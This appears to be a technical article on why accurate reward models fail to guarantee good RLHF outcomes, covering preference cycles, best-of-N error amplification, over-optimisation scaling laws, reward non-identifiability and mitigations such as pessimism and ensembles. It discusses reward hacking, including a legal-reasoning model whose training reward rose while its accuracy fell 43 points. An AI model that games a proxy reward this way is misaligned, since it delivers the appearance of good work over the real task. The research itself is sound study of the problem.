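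## What an accurate reward model does not guarantee

With enough comparisons, a reward model predicts people's choices on pairs like those in its training data about as well as any network in its class can. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, point out that such a guarantee covers one loss function and one distribution of examples. It does not establish that a low loss achieves what people want. Their preferences may not fit any reward, and very different rewards can fit the same comparisons. Training a language model on the reward also changes which responses the reward model has to score.

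### Preferences that no reward can express

The Bradley-Terry model treats log-odds as differences of rewards. Around any three responses A, B and C, these differences cancel:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Real preferences may not fit any reward function. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time. If these log-odds were differences in reward, they would add up to 0. They add up to 3, so no reward can reproduce them, however large the network.

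Such cycles can arise even if every person is consistent. If one person ranks the responses ABC, another BCA and a third CAB, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Preferences without a cycle can fail the condition too. If the log-odds are 1 for A over B and for B over C, they must be 2 for A over C, which means people choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, the sum is 1 instead of 0. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, explain the problem by counting free parameters. A hundred responses form 4,950 pairs, each of which could have its own preference probability, but only 99 of the reward differences can be set independently.

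*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this effect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its reward for a response is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after training to its probability before. The results apply to any score, so they also hold for ordinary reward models.

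Draw three responses to a prompt independently from the distribution that supplies the training pairs, add up the true log-odds around them, and square the sum. The average of this square is the triangle-curl, κ. It is zero exactly when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The excess loss of a reward is its average logistic loss minus the lowest loss that any function of the two responses could reach. Even with no limit on network size, the smallest possible excess loss lies between

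a²κ/6 and κ/24,

where the lower bound requires all true and predicted preference probabilities to lie between a and 1 − a. The proof has three steps.

1. The reward that comes closest to the true log-odds, in mean squared error, gives each response its average log-odds against a random opponent.
2. What this reward misses averages out to zero over the opponents of each response. When we square the sum around three responses, the cross terms therefore vanish, and κ is three times the mean squared miss.
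3. The second derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1/4, so missing the log-odds by u costs at most u²/8. The average cost is at most (κ/3)/8 = κ/24. If the probabilities lie between a and 1 − a, the second derivative is at least a², which gives the lower bound in the same way.

In the cycle above, suppose the three responses are equally likely. Three independent draws all differ with probability 2/9, in which case the squared sum is 9, so κ = 2 and the upper bound is 0.083. The lower bound is 0.024. By symmetry, the reward with the lowest loss gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss on two different responses is 0.693, compared with 0.582 for the true probabilities. Two draws differ with probability 2/3, so the true excess loss is about 0.074, which lies between the two bounds.

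When preferences among three responses form a cycle, a reward model that scores them equally is right half the time. Any strict ranking gets two of the three pairs right and agrees with 58% of choices, but it has a higher loss than equal scores. A network that reads both responses together could learn the cycle and agree with 73% of choices. However, it would not provide a best response to train towards, since each of the three loses to another.

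Wills and colleagues then add the errors from limited network size and limited data. Suppose a network clips its rewards to the range from −B to B and minimises the loss on n comparisons. Suppose also that the closest reward lies in this range and has smoothness s, which is at most 1 here. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss is at most

κ/24 + c·(WL)^(−2s/q) + 8R + 2·ln(1 + e^(2B))·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

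ignoring logarithms in the second term. Here q counts the coordinates of the prompt and the response together, c is a constant, and R is the Rademacher complexity of the clipped networks. The theorem leaves R open, but the pseudodimension P gives a value for it. Clipping does not increase P, and the bound on the number of value patterns from the first section leads to

R ≤ B/n + B·√(2P·ln(2en²/P)/n).

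Since P is of order WL log W, R is of order √(WL/n), up to logarithmic factors. For the network with 21,401 parameters, P is at most about 893,000, so with B = 1 the term 8R falls below 0.05 at about 2 trillion comparisons. With enough data and a large enough network, every term except κ/24 becomes negligible.

The size of κ for human preferences is unknown, and Wills and colleagues leave estimating it to future work. Their theory excludes preferences on which everyone agrees, because the log-odds are then infinite.

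### How optimisation magnifies errors

A language model defines a policy, a probability distribution over the responses to each prompt. People usually compare responses from a base policy, and developers then look for a policy with a higher reward. The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. A response can win only if it is among the N candidates, so best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the base policy. The reward model's average error on the chosen responses is therefore at most N times its average error on the base policy's responses.

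*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. The base policy writes a good response (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a poor one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model ranks the good response above the mediocre one, but it ranks the poor one highest because of an irrelevant feature. When the base policy produces two different responses, the reward model ranks them correctly 92% of the time. Best-of-N gives the following results.

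| Samples, N | Chance of choosing the poor response | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.40 |

A few samples help, because they usually include the good response but not the poor one. With 20 samples, the result is already slightly worse than with one, although the average score keeps rising.

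Unrestricted optimisation has no limit like the factor N. It puts all probability on the response with the highest score, even if the base policy produces that response only once in a trillion samples. An error on this response then counts a trillion times as much as it did in the average over the base policy.

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues proved general versions of this in 2024. If the training data cover every possible case, a small enough average error guarantees that the policy has low regret relative to the best policy. But for any fixed error above zero, some data distributions allow a reward model to have that error while its optimal policy has high regret. This happens when some bad policy produces only behaviour that is rare in the data, because the reward model can then overrate that behaviour while barely raising its average error.

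The positive result is of little use for language models. We can be sure that no response has an error above t only if the average error is below t times the probability of the rarest response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens, so that probability is at most about 10⁻⁹⁴.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, showed how the loss depends on the policy one hopes to match. Let ε be the root mean squared error of the reward model on the base policy's responses. Let C measure how much more likely the hoped-for policy makes its own responses than the base policy does, on average. In the worst case, every method of choosing a response falls short of the hoped-for policy by at least √C·ε/4, for C of at least 16. For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most of order

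C/N + √N·ε,

up to logarithms. The first term falls as more samples make a good response more likely to appear, and the second rises as more samples bring in overrated ones. With ε = 0.01, the second term is 0.1 at N = 100 and covers the whole range of rewards at N = 10,000. Huang and colleagues also constructed problems in which the loss does grow like √N·ε. Even with the best N, the guarantee is of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε.

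For other policies, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the error in the average reward by ε times a coverage coefficient. To compute the coefficient, divide each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the training distribution, then take the root mean square of these ratios over the training distribution. The coefficient is at most √N for best-of-N. The bound does not apply if the new policy produces responses that the training distribution never produces.

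### Measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these, and then optimised policies against the trained models.

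They measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each has become. For best-of-N it is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 10 for 60,000 samples. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

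where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at four times that KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted it with up to 1,000 samples and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

More comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same data did not improve the gold reward, while four times as much new data improved it substantially.

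Optimizing an inaccurate reward model does not always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every reward does not change any choice. Gao and colleagues show that if the errors are independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed, the true reward keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. With equal variances, it rises half as much as the score. The true reward declines only with other kinds of error, such as large overestimates of a few responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most. A reward that ranked only the best 10% of responses correctly came close to the optimal win rate at moderate KL divergence, while errors at the top made the win rate collapse as the divergence grew.

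Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model in which the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt, and D is the largest KL divergence allowed, the average gain in true reward from n comparisons is at most

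σ·√(2·min(D, ln(1 + 2pn))).

A set of n comparisons contains at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn are relevant to the prompt. The largest of m independent normal rewards with standard deviation σ exceeds the average by only about σ·√(2 ln m). With p = 0.001, increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 26 million therefore raises the limit on the best relevant response's reward from 3.6σ to 4.7σ above the average. The best KL limit is about ln(pn), which rises from 5.7 to 10.2.

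In this model, comparisons give no information about responses outside the data, so a reward model that generalises could do better. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on reward models with up to 4 billion parameters, again with a larger model in place of people. They used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(ln n) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest true reward, compared with 99.0% for a curve in ln n and 80.3% for one in √n. The experiment therefore supports slow growth more clearly than the square root in √(ln n).

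A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a weak guide to how well the final policy performs. Wen, Lou and colleagues found only a weak positive correlation between the two, and reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024). *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not produce stronger language models. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tasks, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy is optimised against them.

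DPO omits the reward model but is still prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve to DPO and related methods.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained for legal reasoning lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 test questions while its training reward rose. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and it corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon.

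### Different rewards that fit the same comparisons

Comparisons depend only on reward differences, so no amount of comparison data can determine a constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. This constant can differ between prompts. It does not affect the ranking of the responses, but it matters if a system has to decide whether its best response is good enough. For example, rewards of 5 and 4 produce the same 73% preference as rewards of −4 and −5, even if a reward below zero means the system should not answer.

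Labels on single responses can supply the missing constant. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses them in a model where each response has an average reward and a spread. The paper proves that two kinds of label on individual responses determine the average and the spread, neither of which can be determined from comparisons alone.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that very clear preferences reveal little about the size of a reward difference, and that choices without noise reveal only the order of the rewards. For example, rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 lead to the same noiseless choices as rewards of 0, 1 and 100. But a policy is a probability distribution over responses, so the sizes matter. A policy that writes the worst and best responses half the time each is worse than one that always writes the middle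 response under the first set of rewards (an average of 0.75 against 1), but far better under the second (50 against 1).

Habits and limited attention cause a more serious ambiguity. Suppose people choose the longer of two responses 73% of the time. Its reward may be higher by 1, or the two may be equally good and people may choose the longer one by default. Its reward may even be lower by 1, with a default strong enough to outweigh the difference. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that any reward fits the comparisons if each pair can have its own default. A larger network or more comparisons of the same kind can't determine which explanation is right, so a policy trained on the assumption that the longer response is better may just learn to write longer answers.

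### Limiting the damage

Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) proved that when this training uses the true reward, the trained policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training prompts. Their result assumes a linear reward and prompts that cover its features well enough.

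The KL penalty helps less with a learned reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. A KL limit also only weakly restrains increases in the probability of rare responses, because it limits an average of log probability ratios. A divergence of 10 can raise a response's probability from one in a trillion to 39%. Best-of-60,000 sampling has the same divergence but can raise that probability to at most 60,000 in a trillion. Fluri and colleagues showed that a reward model with low error can still lead to a policy with high regret when training includes such penalties.

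Collecting new comparisons after optimisation directly addresses the change of distribution. In the example with three responses, only 4% of pairs from the base policy compare the poor response with a better one. If people compare responses chosen by best-of-100 instead, the share is 23%, so the new reward model's training data covers the previous model's mistake about six times as often. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies this cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimising the policy. The 2026 survey reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but by less each time.

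It also matters which responses people label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a bound on regret that depends on the remaining reward error and on how well the labelled responses cover a path of policies. This path leads from the best policy for the learned reward to the best policy for the true reward. Since the true reward is unknown, the paper's method chooses responses that cover the paths for a class of possible rewards.

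Fresh comparisons, sampled from the current policy, cannot overcome every limitation of the networks. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO on fixed data with DPO on fresh comparisons, assuming unlimited data. Fresh comparisons can improve the result when the networks can represent neither the true reward nor the best policy. If the networks can represent the true reward but not the best policy, DPO can still do worse than training with a separate reward model, even with carefully chosen fresh pairs.

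A pessimistic method avoids responses whose high scores have little support in the data. Huang and colleagues multiply each response's probability under the base policy by

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response becomes more than 11 times as likely, however rare it was. With a suitable β, the shortfall is at most of order √C·ε, which matches the limit for all methods, and the guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose and then fell with more samples, while the pessimistic method kept its accuracy. The best β depends on C and ε, which developers do not know, so they have to tune it.

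Another way to be pessimistic is to train an ensemble of several reward models and use, for example, the lowest of their scores. If five models each overrate a bad response with probability 10%, independently, the probability that all five do so is 1 in 100,000. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that such ensembles nearly eliminated over-optimisation for best-of-N, and prevented it in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. In the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it, because their members often make the same mistakes. If people choose longer answers by default, for example, every reward model trained on their comparisons can learn to overrate length.
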